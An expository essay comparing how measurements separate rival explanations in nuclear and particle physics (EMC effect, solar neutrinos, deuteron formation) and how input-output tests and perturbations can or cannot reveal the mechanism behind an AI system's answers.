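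In a 2013 review, *The EMC Effect and High Momentum Nucleons in Nuclei*, Hen and colleagues built a model with a mean-field part and a correlated part, and allowed the structure of the nucleons to change in one part or the other. Both versions described the existing EMC data equally well.

Comparing many nuclei adds some information. If paired nucleons change by the same amount in every nucleus, the effect should grow with the number of pairs, which it does. If mean-field nucleons changed by the same amount in every nucleus, the effect would shrink slightly as more nucleons joined pairs, so a mean-field account needs a change that grows from light to heavy nuclei. That is physically reasonable, since the average field is also stronger in larger nuclei, but it gives the modeller more freedom.

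### The correlation with close pairs

Physicists can estimate the number of close pairs with a separate measurement. An electron that scatters from a single stationary nucleon cannot produce an *x* above 1. When *x* is between about 1.5 and 2, most of the scattering comes from nucleons in close pairs. In this range, the scattering rate per nucleon in a nucleus is a nearly constant multiple of the rate in deuterium. This multiple, *a*₂, measures how common close pairs are compared with deuterium, and is about 4.7 for carbon.

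Weinstein, Piasetzky and colleagues showed in *Short Range Correlations and the EMC Effect* (2011) that *a*₂ has a nearly linear relation to the EMC effect:

−d*R*/d*x* ≈ 0.08(*a*₂ − 1)

Here *R* is the EMC ratio, and the left side is how steeply *R* falls between *x* = 0.35 and *x* = 0.7. For carbon, the formula gives a slope of 0.30, or a fall of about 0.10 over that range. Deuterium lies on the line automatically, because its *R* and *a*₂ are both 1 by definition.

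Beryllium has a low average density, but experimenters at Jefferson Lab in Virginia found that its EMC effect is about as large as that of carbon, which is much denser. Beryllium's nucleons spend much of their time in two tight clusters, so a typical nucleon has close neighbours even though the nucleus as a whole is spread out. The measurement counts against models in which only the average density matters.

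The correlation between the EMC effect and the number of close nucleon pairs does not show that the pairs cause the effect. Crowding could cause both, by increasing the number of pairs and changing the structure of every nucleon nearby. In 2012, Arrington and colleagues compared an explanation in which the effect depends on how many close neighbours a nucleon has with one in which it depends on the high momentum of nucleons in pairs. Neither explanation fit the data clearly better.

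In 2019, the CLAS collaboration at Jefferson Lab extracted the change in structure per pair for nuclei from carbon to lead. The change depended on *x* in nearly the same way in all of them, as expected if a pair changes in the same way in every nucleus. But any mechanism whose effect is proportional to the number of pairs would also give this result.

### Tagging the struck nucleon

Measurements on more nuclei would extend the correlation, but each would still add up scattering from all the nucleons. Tagged scattering sorts events by the momentum the struck nucleon had before the collision. The simplest target is deuterium, because the proton and neutron in a stationary deuteron have equal and opposite momenta. When an electron hits a quark in the proton, the neutron often flies out with almost the momentum it already had, so measuring the neutron's momentum gives approximately the proton's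 initial momentum.

Experimenters can then compare slow protons with fast ones. If the change in structure occurs mainly in close pairs, it should be small for slow protons and increase sharply for fast ones. If it comes from a mean field that acts on all nucleons, it should depend much less on momentum. Two detectors at Jefferson Lab are meant for this comparison. The Backward Angle Neutron Detector records neutrons from events in which the electron hit the proton, and the Large Acceptance Detector records protons from events in which the electron hit the neutron.

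Both look for particles that come out backwards, away from the debris of the collision. Debris from the struck nucleon can hit the other nucleon and change its momentum, which would mislabel the event, but this happens less often in the backward direction. If the change in structure turned out to be larger for fast nucleons, that would count against a uniform mean-field change. Physicists would still need the size of the increase and its dependence on *x* to decide between close pairs and binding, because the correction to a nucleon's structure also grows with its momentum in the binding calculations of Kulagin and Petti.

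## Measurements that separated rival mechanisms in solar neutrinos and deuteron production

Measuring the parts of a total separately, as tagged scattering does, ended a dispute of more than thirty years about solar neutrinos. A more recent measurement is strong evidence against a leading explanation of how deuterons form in proton collisions, but physicists still disagree about what should replace it.

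### The missing solar neutrinos

Fusion in the Sun's core produces neutrinos, particles with no electric charge and almost no mass that pass through most matter without interacting. Neutrinos come in three types, electron, muon and tau, and the Sun produces only electron neutrinos. From the late 1960s, the American chemist Raymond Davis and his colleagues tried to count them with a tank of 615 tonnes of dry-cleaning fluid, deep in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota. Occasionally, an electron neutrino turned one of the fluid's chlorine atoms into argon, and every month or two the team extracted and counted the argon atoms.

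Over about 25 years, the measured capture rate averaged 2.56 ± 0.23 solar neutrino units (SNU), where 1 SNU is one capture per second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. The standard solar model predicted about 7.6 SNU, with an uncertainty of a little over 1 SNU.

This rate alone could not show whether the Sun produced fewer neutrinos than predicted or whether two-thirds of them had changed type on the way, since muon and tau neutrinos don't turn chlorine into argon. The rate depends roughly on the product φ*s*, where φ is the number of neutrinos that arrive and *s* is the share that are still electron neutrinos. A small change to the solar model would have lowered φ sharply, because most of the expected captures came from boron-8 neutrinos, whose number varies roughly as the 25th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre. A core 4% cooler would produce only about 36% as many. By the 1990s, other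 neutrino detectors and studies of sound waves in the Sun had made a cooler core hard to defend, but no experiment had measured φ and *s* separately.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Ontario did so with 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, whose hydrogen nuclei are deuterons. An electron neutrino can turn a deuteron into two protons and an electron. All three types of neutrino can split a deuteron into a proton and a neutron, and each type does so at the same rate. In 2002, the SNO collaboration converted the rates of these two reactions into numbers of boron-8 neutrinos.

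| Boron-8 neutrinos reaching the Earth | Millions per cm² per second |
|---|---|
| Electron neutrinos, measured | 1.76 ± 0.11 |
| All types, measured | 5.09 ± 0.62 |
| All types, according to the solar model | 5.05 ± 0.9 |

Subtracting the first number from the second leaves 3.33 ± 0.63 million muon and tau neutrinos, more than five standard errors above zero. If neutrinos kept their type, the two numbers would agree whatever the Sun's temperature, because a cooler core would lower both equally. The measured total also matched the solar model, so there was no reason to assume a cooler Sun.

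SNO could check this with neutrinos that bounce off electrons. Muon and tau neutrinos do so at only about 15% of the rate of electron neutrinos, so this reaction should give 1.76 + 0.15 × 3.33 = 2.26. SNO measured 2.39 ± 0.27.

These counts showed that neutrinos change type, but not how. Later in 2002, the KamLAND experiment in Japan also detected fewer antineutrinos from nuclear reactors than expected. That favoured oscillation, in which neutrinos change type simply as they travel, over explanations that relied on the Sun's magnetic field.

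### Two accounts of how deuterons form

Deuterons, the nuclei that neutrinos split in SNO, also form in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, and physicists want to know how. Each collision produces new protons, neutrons and their antiparticles, some of which bind into deuterons or antideuterons. Their survival is surprising because a deuteron's binding energy is only 2.2 MeV, while particles in the collision typically have kinetic energies of about 100 MeV. *Why Do Light Nuclei Survive at the Large Hadron Collider?* (Tripathy and Sahoo, 2026) points out that understanding how these nuclei form also helps the search for dark matter. Antideuterons from space could be a sign of dark matter, but ordinary cosmic-ray collisions make them too, and astronomers need to know how many.

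The statistical hadronization model, or thermal model, treats a deuteron like any other hadron. As the hot matter cools, quarks and gluons combine into hadrons. The number of each kind depends only on its mass, its number of spin states, and the temperature and volume of the source. With a temperature of 156 MeV, the model matches the yields of both ordinary hadrons and light nuclei in lead–lead collisions, but it doesn't specify how the nuclei form. A deuteron is larger than the typical gap between particles in the source, so it could hardly exist there. Supporters of the model suggest that the source contains compact droplets of quarks and gluons that turn into nuclei later.

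In the coalescence model, the source emits only separate protons and neutrons. A proton and a neutron can then bind into a deuteron if they are close together and have nearly the same velocity. The yield therefore depends on how tightly packed the nucleons are in the source and on the deuteron's size.

### Why the two yields nearly coincide

Mrówczyński (2020), in *Production of light nuclei at colliders*, derived formulas for both yields and compared them. In the thermal model, the number of particles with mass *m* and *g* spin states is approximately

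*N* ≈ *gV*(*mT*/2π)^(3/2) e^(−*m*/*T*)

where *V* is the volume and *T* the temperature, in units that set the speed of light and similar constants to 1. A deuteron has about twice the mass of a proton, so its yield contains e^(−2*m*/*T*), the square of the exponential for the proton. At 156 MeV, each extra nucleon therefore makes a nucleus about 400 times rarer. The coalescence yield contains the same square for a different reason. It takes a proton and a neutron to make a deuteron, and the source emits about equal numbers of both, so the number of possible pairs grows as the square of the number of protons.

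Apart from relativistic corrections, both of Mrówczyński's formulas can take the same form:

*N*_D ≈ ¾ *N*² (2πħ)³/(*VW*)

Here *N* is the number of protons, *V* is the volume they occupy, and *W* is the corresponding volume in momentum, which is larger if their momenta vary more. The ¾ appears because a proton and a neutron can combine their spins in four ways, and three of these match a deuteron. The two models use different values for the other quantities. For the most head-on lead–lead collisions, these are:

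| | Thermal model | Coalescence model |
|---|---|---|
| Protons counted | only those emitted directly | all, 2.51 times as many |
| *V* | 3,590 fm³ | 4,340 fm³ |
| *W* | 0.31 GeV³ | 4.8 GeV³ |

The coalescence model includes protons from the decay of heavier particles, which raises its yield by a factor of 2.51² = 6.3. But the source has expanded by the time coalescence occurs, which spreads the momenta and makes *VW* almost 19 times as large. The coalescence yield is therefore about 0.34 times the thermal one, or 0.52 times with relativistic corrections. For three groups of less head-on collisions, Mrówczyński obtained ratios of 0.61, 0.65 and 0.51, although the number of deuterons fell by a factor of five from the most to the least head-on collisions. He found no deeper reason for the similarity and called it a game of numbers, since the quantities that describe the source at its earlier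 and later stages are related.

Uncertainty about the source could easily account for the factor-of-two difference. In the most head-on collisions, a source radius of 3.3 fm instead of 4.3 fm would make the two yields equal. In an earlier comparison, *Production of light nuclei in the thermal and coalescence models*, Mrówczyński (2016) found thermal yields six to eight times as large as the coalescence ones. He took the radius from pion measurements, which gave 7.0 fm for the same collisions. Most of the gap disappeared when he used protons instead.

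The comparison also doesn't test the thermal model independently, because Mrówczyński chose the factor of 2.51 to make that model reproduce the measured ratio of 0.0036 deuterons per proton.

### From small collisions to large ones

Comparing the deuteron-to-proton ratio across collisions of different sizes did not separate the thermal and coalescence mechanisms. Physicists usually measure size by multiplicity, the number of charged particles a collision produces. The ratio rises smoothly with multiplicity, from proton–proton through proton–lead to lead–lead collisions, and Tripathy and Sahoo's review shows that a thermal calculation and a coalescence calculation both follow this rise.

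In the thermal model, the ratio is lower in small collisions because every new baryon (a proton, a neutron or a heavier relative) must be produced with a matching antibaryon, and a small source seldom has enough energy and space for two of each. In the coalescence model, the ratio is lower because two nucleons from a source smaller than a deuteron are too close together to match the deuteron's spread-out wave function. In Mrówczyński's formula, this reduces the yield by about 69% for a source radius of 1.5 fm, typical of proton–proton collisions, but by only 18% for 4.3 fm.

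Other ratios could in principle distinguish between the models. *Light nucleus and hypernucleus production at RHIC and LHC energies* (Aichelin, Andronic and colleagues, 2026), co-written by developers of rival models, discusses the hypertriton, a very loosely bound nucleus made of a proton, a neutron and a heavier particle called a Λ. It compares the hypertriton's yield with that of helium-3, after adjusting for how common Λ particles are. Coalescence predicts that this ratio falls as collisions become smaller, while the thermal model predicts a slight rise. The measurements are still too imprecise to decide between them.

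Mrówczyński proposed comparing the yields of lithium-4 and helium-4. The two nuclei have nearly the same mass, but lithium-4 has five spin states and helium-4 has one, so the thermal model predicts 4.3 times as many lithium-4 nuclei in every collision. Lithium-4 is also large and unstable, which reduces its yield in the coalescence model. If its radius is 3 fm, his coalescence formulas give a ratio of about 2 for a source radius of 4.3 fm and 0.8 for 2.5 fm. The radius of lithium-4 is unknown, but no value in the expected range of 2.5 to 3.5 fm would raise the coalescence ratio to the thermal value. To measure the yield, experimenters would have to reconstruct lithium-4 from its decay products, a proton and a helium-3 nucleus.

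### Pairing deuterons with pions

In *Observation of deuteron and antideuteron formation from resonance-decay nucleons*, the ALICE Collaboration (2025) instead measured correlations between the momenta of deuterons and pions from the same 13 TeV proton–proton collision.

The method relies on the Delta resonance, an excited state of a nucleon that decays into a nucleon and a pion after about 1.5 fm/*c*. The Delta's mass determines how fast the two move apart. If the nucleon then joins another to form a deuteron, the deuteron and the pion still have a characteristic relative momentum of about 240 MeV/*c*. If the source instead emits deuterons directly, they contain no nucleons from Delta decays, and there should be no excess of deuteron-pion pairs at that momentum.

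To look for an excess, physicists calculate the correlation function

*C*(*k*\*) = 𝒩 × *N*_same(*k*\*)/*N*_mixed(*k*\*)

where *k*\* is the momentum of either particle as seen by an observer for whom the pair has no overall momentum. *N*_same counts pairs from the same collision, and *N*_mixed counts pairs made by taking the pion and the deuteron from different collisions, which cannot have influenced each other. The constant 𝒩 sets *C* to 1 at high *k*\*. A value above 1 means that pairs with that relative momentum are more common than chance would produce.

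The collaboration simulated three possibilities:

| Simulated process | Correlation near 240 MeV/*c* |
|---|---|
| The source emits deuterons directly, and only electric forces act afterwards | No peak or dip |
| The source emits deuterons directly, and they then collide with pions | A dip, because pions of this momentum break up many deuterons |
| Deuterons form from nucleons, some of which come from Delta decays | A peak |

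In all three simulations, electric attraction or repulsion also changes the correlation at very low momentum. Adjusting the models' parameters could shift or rescale these features, but it did not turn a dip into a peak.

The data came from a billion collisions recorded between 2015 and 2018, drawn from the 0.17% with the most particles. Positive and negative pions both showed a clear peak. The collaboration fitted the peak with the Delta's shape as measured in pion–proton pairs, plus electric forces and a smooth background. The fit was good, with a χ² of 14 for 15 degrees of freedom.

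A different parent particle could also have produced a peak. Some experiments have reported hints of a dibaryon, a bound state of a nucleon and a Delta, which might decay into a pion and a deuteron. The collaboration estimated that such decays would account for at most 28.5% of deuterons even if all of them produced one, and more realistically for 9.5%. The expected shape also did not match the peak, and a fit that left the size of this contribution free allowed at most 1%.

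### From the peak to 90%

The peak contained 0.533 pion–deuteron pairs for every detected deuteron. Suppose each of a deuteron's two nucleons has a probability *P* of coming from a Delta, and the detector registers 71.5% of the pions from those decays. The expected number of pairs per deuteron is then 2 × 0.715 × *P*, so *P* is 0.373. The chance that at least one of the two nucleons came from a Delta is

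1 − (1 − 0.373)² = 0.606

The share is 60.6 ± 4.1%. This figure depends on the 71.5% obtained from a detector simulation and on the assumption that the origins of the two nucleons are independent.

The collaboration then made two corrections that depend more heavily on models. Some pions from Delta decays leave at angles the detector doesn't cover. The collaboration used two simulations of proton collisions to estimate this loss at 15.5%, and correcting for it raises the share to 68.7 ± 4.6%. Nucleons can also come from other resonances, whose signals are too broad and weak to measure one by one. A statistical model predicts that Deltas are involved in 77.3% of the deuterons with a resonance parent, so dividing 68.7% by 0.773 gives a total of 88.9 ± 6.3% for all resonances.

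The paper's abstract calls the evidence for about 90% "model-independent", a description that fits the existence of the peak much better than the percentage. According to the methods section, the collaboration could estimate the lost pions only with simulations and could not measure the total from all resonances. The quoted error also assumes that the predicted 77.3% holds in real collisions. Taking this number from a statistical model is not contradictory, since such a model can correctly predict how many resonances a collision produces even if it is wrong about where deuterons come from.

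Statistical calculations suggest that 43% of all nucleons in these collisions come from Deltas. If every deuteron formed from two nucleons regardless of their origin, 1 − 0.57² = 67.5% of deuterons would contain at least one nucleon from a Delta, close to the corrected 68.7%. If half the deuterons instead came directly from the source, the share would be only about 34%. The remaining 11% of deuterons could also have formed from combining nucleons that didn't come from a resonance.

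### A difference that tuning could not remove

SNO and the ALICE Collaboration each measured something for which the rival mechanisms predicted different results, whatever their parameters. A modeller could match the Homestake rate by lowering the Sun's temperature, but no temperature would make SNO's two neutrino counts differ. Similarly, changing the temperature and volume in the thermal model changes the numbers of deuterons and pions, but it doesn't make any of them come from the same parent particle.

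SNO's test was the stricter of the two. If neutrinos keep their type, the two counts must be equal, whatever else is true of the Sun. The argument from the pion–deuteron peak also assumes that only a decay can produce a peak of that size, but the simulations covered only the processes the collaboration had included. The peak is evidence only against direct emission. It doesn't show what happens between the Delta and the deuteron, and other physicists soon proposed a different account of that stage.

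### With or without a pion's help

Two free nucleons cannot merge into a deuteron by themselves, because energy and momentum would not both be conserved. Something else has to carry away the excess energy, and in a pion-catalysed reaction a nearby pion does this. The pion briefly merges with one nucleon to form a Delta, which then reacts with the other nucleon to produce a deuteron and a pion. The reaction can also run backwards and break up a deuteron, so deuterons may form and break up repeatedly.

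Mrówczyński argues that coalescence needs no third particle, because the quantum uncertainty in the energy of a nucleon that has just left such a small source is large enough to cover the mismatch. He also estimates that a deuteron takes roughly 100 fm/*c* to form, far longer than the source exists, so he doubts that one could form and break up inside it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject that estimate in *Shedding Light on (Anti-)nuclei Production with Pion-Nucleus Femtoscopy* and cite quantum calculations in which the delay is negligible.

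Zhang and colleagues simulated pion-catalysed reactions in proton–proton collisions in a study first released in November 2025 and since revised. Without later scattering between the pion and the deuteron, the correlation peaked at about 220 MeV/*c*, above the measured peak at about 150 MeV/*c*. When they included the scattering, the simulated peak moved to the measured position and matched the data well. Their coalescence simulation gave a peak that was too weak and at too low a momentum, about 120 MeV/*c*, with a small dip near 220 MeV/*c* that the data do not show. The thermal model gave an even weaker peak and a deeper dip. They concluded that deuterons form mainly through pion-catalysed reactions.

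Zhang and colleagues' case against direct emission agrees with the ALICE result, but their case against coalescence is less secure. They fitted a single weight for pairs from Delta decays to the pion–proton data, then used the same weight for deuterons. This is better than fitting it again, but the weight was 1.8, which they say means that the simulation underestimates direct Delta decays. That shortage could also weaken the peak in their coalescence curve. The ALICE Collaboration's coalescence simulation did produce a strong peak, although it left out the scattering that Zhang and colleagues consider essential.

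### Does scattering add to the peak?

Physicists have explained the peak's position in several ways. The ALICE Collaboration attributed the shift to Deltas that form again and decay late, when their surroundings have cooled. Its fit gave a temperature of 20 ± 2 MeV, whereas other measurements of proton–proton collisions give a temperature above 100 MeV when hadrons stop colliding. An earlier calculation of pion-catalysed reactions matched the peak's position only when the Delta's mass was lowered by about 70 MeV.

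Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum interference effects enhanced in π+p femtoscopic correlation functions*, studied the simpler case of pions and protons. A pion and a proton that did not come from the same Delta can still scatter off each other. Liu and colleagues found that interference between the incoming and scattered waves produces a peak near 140 MeV/*c*. Delta decays produce a peak near 220 MeV/*c*, and the measured peak mixes the two.

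The balance between them changes with the pair's sideways motion. A fast Delta is more likely to leave the source before it decays, so decays should contribute more among fast pairs. The measured peak moves as expected, from near 140 MeV/*c* for the slowest pairs to near 200 MeV/*c* for the fastest. Liu and colleagues fitted the data with four free parameters, so a good fit to any one curve is not very surprising. The shift across six groups of pairs is better evidence because the fitted share of late decays rises steadily with speed, as their explanation requires.

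If scattering also contributes to the pion–deuteron peak, the ALICE Collaboration misattributed some pairs to Delta decays, and both the 60.6% and the 88.9% are too high. The collaboration treated the strong force between pions and deuterons as negligible because their scattering lengths are small. But scattering lengths describe collisions at low momentum, and the disputed effect is strongest at higher momentum. The collaboration also reasoned that elastic collisions could not change the correlation, since a pair has the same relative momentum before and after, but it did not account for interference between the two waves.

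Scattering casts more doubt on the percentages than on the conclusion that most deuterons do not come directly from the source. Zhang and colleagues included scattering in their thermal calculation and still could not reproduce the measured peak. Liu and colleagues have not yet published their own calculation for deuterons.

### Lead collisions and further tests

The pion–deuteron measurement used only proton–proton collisions, while the thermal model had its most striking successes with lead–lead collisions. The mechanism could differ between them because the source in a lead–lead collision is larger and lasts longer, which gives pions more time to break up deuterons and form new ones. The measurement would also be harder in lead–lead collisions, where each deuteron comes with far more unrelated pions that dilute the peak. Tripathy and Sahoo expect progress from the upgraded ALICE detector,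 which can record about 50,000 lead–lead collisions per second.

*Λ(1520) as a probe of resonance-driven deuteron formation at the LHC* (Tripathy and Christiansen, 2026) proposes using a longer-lived parent. The Λ(1520) resonance survives for about 13 fm/*c* on average and can decay into a proton and a kaon. If the proton joins a deuteron, it contributes roughly half of the deuteron's momentum. Experimenters could therefore combine each kaon's momentum with half of a deuteron's and calculate the mass of the particle that would have produced the kaon and proton. Coalescence should produce a peak at the mass of the Λ(1520). This peak should be easier to identify than the Delta's, because the Λ(1520) has a much narrower range of masses.

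In a simulation of 1.5 billion collisions, coalescence produced about 18,800 pairs in the peak over a background of 328,000, a signal of 32 standard errors. The thermal model produced no peak. ALICE has already recorded about 10,000 times as many collisions in its current run, so it should have enough events. The difficulty will be subtracting the background and identifying the particles accurately, especially as only about 0.8% of protons come from this resonance.

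Tripathy and Christiansen did not simulate pion-catalysed reactions. A Λ(1520) usually decays after the surrounding matter has thinned out, when few pions are nearby. A strong peak might therefore be evidence against the explanation that nearly every deuteron needs a pion to form, but someone would first have to calculate how large a peak pion-catalysed reactions can produce.

Balance functions offer a test that does not depend on a particular resonance. A collision conserves the number of baryons minus antibaryons, so every new deuteron requires two extra antibaryons in the same event. Experimenters can measure where these antibaryons go relative to the deuteron and compare the pattern with the one around single protons. If deuterons form late from neighbouring nucleons, the pattern should reflect the antibaryons that balanced each nucleon separately. If the source emits deuterons directly,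 the pattern should already be largely fixed when hadrons first form. The two models can therefore predict different patterns even if they predict the same number of deuterons.

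## What inputs and outputs can reveal about an AI system

Different mechanisms can produce the same total score on an AI benchmark, just as they can produce the same number of deuterons from a collision. But people who test AI systems can often see each answer as well as the score, and in principle they could try every possible input.

Suppose a system reads three votes, each yes or no, and should report what the majority chose. There are eight possible sets of votes. A behavioural evaluation, which is a test that uses only a system's inputs and outputs, covers four of them. At least four wrong rules score 75% on it:

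| Rule | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, no | No, yes, yes | No, no, no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the majority (correct) | yes | yes | yes | no | 100% |
| Always answer yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 75% |
| Copy the first vote | yes | yes | no | no | 75% |
| Copy the third vote | yes | no | yes | no | 75% |
| Answer yes if the first two votes are both yes | yes | yes | no | no | 75% |

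If the system always gives the same answer to the same votes, its function is the complete list of its answers to the eight inputs. There are 2⁸ = 256 such functions, and 64 of them score 75% on this test.

The separate answers narrow the possible functions to 16. If the only error is on "no, yes, yes", the system neither answers yes every time nor copies the third vote. It could still be copying the first vote or checking whether the first two are both yes. Testing "yes, no, no" would distinguish those two rules, and testing all eight inputs would leave a single function.

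Different mechanisms can still compute the same function. Suppose all eight answers match the first vote. One system might copy that vote to the output. Another might check whether the first two votes agree, then report the second vote if they do and its opposite if they don't, which also always gives the first vote. Reversing the result of that comparison would make all of the second system's answers wrong, but the first system has no comparison to reverse.

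The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Block argued that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on its internal mechanism, so a conversation could not settle the question. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already raised the same possibility in 1956 as an objection to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence.

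### Moore's theorem

In 1956, the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can determine even the input-output behavior of an unknown machine. He studied sequential machines, which have a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine's input and current state determine its next state, and its output depends on its state.

Moore let the experimenter use several identical copies of the machine and try a different series of inputs on each. He proved that for any such experiment, there are other machines that would have given exactly the same record, even though some further experiment would distinguish them from the original.

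Suppose a lamp is off, and each press of a button switches it on or off. An experimenter presses the button ten times and sees the lamp alternate. A rival device with only 11 states could produce the same result by counting the presses, alternating for the first ten and then staying off. An eleventh press would rule out this device, but not one that alternates for a hundred presses before staying off. As with the mass of the photon, further experiments can rule out any particular rival, but some rival will always fit the results so far.

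The conclusion changes if the experimenter knows that the device has at most ten states. The experimenter can observe the lamp eleven times, once at the start and once after each of the ten presses, so the device must have been in the same state at two of those times. After the second, it repeats what it did after the first. The lamp looked the same both times, so the repeated stretch contains an even number of presses, and the lamp will keep alternating forever. Ten presses therefore prove the rule only when combined with the ten-state limit, which the presses cannot establish.

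A language model that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, but far too many for anyone to test them all. If the model distinguishes 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten fragments.

### When the complete function fixes the weights

Assumptions about how a system is built can narrow down its possible mechanisms much more than a limit on its size can. For some neural networks, the outputs for all possible inputs determine the parameters almost uniquely.

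These networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule, max(0, sum), is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit.

Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, never changes the function such a network computes. Neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, 3 × max(0, 2*x* − 4) and 6 × max(0, *x* − 2) are equal for every *x*.

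Swapping neurons within a layer or rescaling their weights can leave a ReLU network's function unchanged. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) asked whether any other changes to the weights do the same. They studied networks in which no layer is wider than the one before. For every such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines all its weights apart from these swaps and rescalings. This proves that such networks exist, but not that a particular trained network is one of them.

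In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Körding showed how to recover a ReLU network's weights from its inputs and outputs. The slope of the network's output stays constant until a unit switches on or off. With two inputs *x* and *y*, a first-layer unit that computes max(0, *x* + 2*y* − 4) switches along the line *x* + 2*y* = 4. If the slope changes at (4, 0) and (0, 2), and both points are known to belong to the same unit, its weights and bias must be in the ratio 1 : 2 : −4. The line gives them only up to sign and scale, so the method needs further steps to settle the sign.

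Units in deeper layers switch along boundaries that bend where they cross the boundaries of earlier units. Rolnick and Körding used these bends to identify each unit's layer. They proved that, under certain conditions, the arrangement of regions determines the network's architecture, weights and biases. Their algorithm worked on trained and untrained networks.

The conditions are needed because some ReLU networks allow weight changes other than swaps and rescalings that leave the function the same. If two units in the same layer both compute max(0, *x* − 2), with outgoing weights of 4 and 2 to the same output, only the sum of those weights, 6, affects the function. If a unit never switches on, its outgoing weights can be anything. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) reviews evidence that many such hidden symmetries may exist, depending on the weights.

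Rolnick and Körding's proof excludes them by assuming, roughly, that different combinations of active units produce different linear functions. Later work calls this the linear region assumption. *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) notes that there was no simple way to check it, even with access to the weights.

Large language models do not meet the conditions of these proofs. They contain attention layers, which multiply computed quantities together, and many use activation functions other than ReLU. Their layers often widen and narrow again. Users enter text rather than arbitrary real numbers, so they cannot follow a boundary through a continuous space of inputs. They also often receive sampled words instead of exact outputs.

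The proofs also assume that the system is a ReLU network. Block's table, which has no weights to recover, could give the same answers as such a network to every input anyone could type.

### How many perturbations does a test need?

Nobody can record a large model's output for every possible input, so testers have to choose informative inputs. One method is to change part of the input and check whether the output changes as it should. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) calculated how many such changes, or perturbations, a tester needs to find out which inputs a system uses.

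They consider a system that receives *n* positive numbers *v*₁ to *v*ₙ and reports a positive number

π(*v*) = κ × *v*₁^θ₁ × *v*₂^θ₂ × … × *v*ₙ^θₙ

The constant κ sets the overall size of the answer. The exponent θᵢ describes how strongly the answer depends on input *i*, and is zero if the system ignores that input. If a perturbation multiplies each input *v*ᵢ by *a*ᵢ, and *r* is the new answer divided by the old one, then

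log *r* = θ₁ log *a*₁ + θ₂ log *a*₂ + … + θₙ log *a*ₙ

Several perturbations give several such equations, which combine into

log **r** = *U*θ

Each row of the matrix *U* contains the logarithms of one perturbation's factors. Khanbayov and colleagues proved that the responses determine all the exponents exactly when *U* has rank *n*. A system with *n* inputs therefore needs *n* perturbations whose rows are linearly independent. This is the same rank test as before, but it holds globally, not just locally, because the equations are linear in θ.

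Doubling an input adds a row with log 2 in one column. Multiplying the same input by eight adds three times that row, so the rank stays the same. The larger change can measure the same exponent more precisely when answers are noisy, but it cannot replace a change to another input.

### The droplet and the ruler

Khanbayov and colleagues applied this to videos of water droplets falling past a printed ruler. The systems were vision–language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. Each model had to report the droplet's speed, which is the product of three numbers:

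speed = pixels moved per frame × millimetres per pixel × frames per second

The model can get the first number from the droplet's motion and the second from the ruler, and the prompt states the third. A correct measurement has θ = (1, 1, 1), because doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the speed.

The first perturbation changes the scale of the ruler but leaves the droplet's motion unchanged. The second enlarges or shrinks the whole picture. The number of pixels the droplet moves and the distance each pixel represents then change in inverse proportion, so the speed should stay the same. The third changes the frame rate stated in the prompt. The table shows how different systems would respond to a doubling in each case.

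| System | θ | Ruler scale | Picture size | Stated frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures correctly | (1, 1, 1) | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Ignores the ruler | (1, 0, 1) | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | (1, 1, 0) | ×2 | ×1 | ×1 |
| Always gives the same answer | (0, 0, 0) | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 |

The ruler test alone cannot distinguish a system that ignores the ruler from one that ignores everything. The picture-size test alone cannot distinguish a correct system from one that always gives the same answer. The two tests together still cannot distinguish the correct system from the one that ignores the frame rate. All three tests together distinguish every row.

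The paper's slogan that one perturbation is never enough applies to the claim that a system uses *all* its inputs. By the same theorem, changing the ruler alone determines θ₂, which is enough to show whether a system of this form uses the ruler. If the system doesn't respond, this test can't show whether it was measuring anything else.

### What a blind system would score

Khanbayov and colleagues also asked each model for the distance between two marks on the ruler, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true value. Interpreting the score requires knowing how well a model could do without looking at the ruler.

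The test had three equally common conditions, in which the ruler showed its real scale, half that scale or double it. No single answer can be within 10% of the correct value in more than one condition, so a model that ignores the ruler has an expected score of at most 1/3. Random guessing doesn't raise this limit, because each guess is still right in at most one condition.

In general, this upper limit, the blind baseline, equals the share of the most common condition. It doesn't depend on the formula with exponents, and testers can calculate it before running any model. The baseline equals that share only if the conditions' true values are far enough apart and nothing else in the input reveals which condition applies. If two of the true values were 1.5 and 1.6 millimetres, an answer of 1.55 would be correct for both, and the baseline would be higher.

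The researchers combined 27 video clips with three versions of the ruler and three wordings of the prompt, which made 243 questions per model. Neither Qwen2.5-VL-7B nor Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answered any of them correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered one of 240 correctly, after the researchers excluded three replies they could not read as numbers.

These scores are far below the baseline, but they could still come from models that ignored the ruler. The marks were 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) apart. Qwen3-VL answered 1 millimetre every time and Gemini did so 236 times, while Qwen2.5-VL mostly answered 0.5. These answers were wrong in every condition. If the marks had been a millimetre apart, Qwen3-VL would have scored exactly 1/3 by giving the same answer.

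The researchers themselves at first mistook this ruler for a millimetre ruler. They found the mistake when the speeds they calculated from the videos differed by 40% on average from those expected under the laws of free fall. With the right scale, the difference fell to 6.7%.

In a further test, they told the models to ignore the video and report a fixed speed along with the ruler's real scale. All three complied every time, and each scored exactly 1/3, which was higher than any model had scored when it was supposed to use the video.

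A score a little above 1/3 would not have proved much either. With 243 independent answers, a model would need a true success rate of about 41% to have an 80% chance of showing a significant improvement over the baseline. Answers about the same clip are probably related, which would raise the required rate to between 47% and 51% under the researchers' assumptions.

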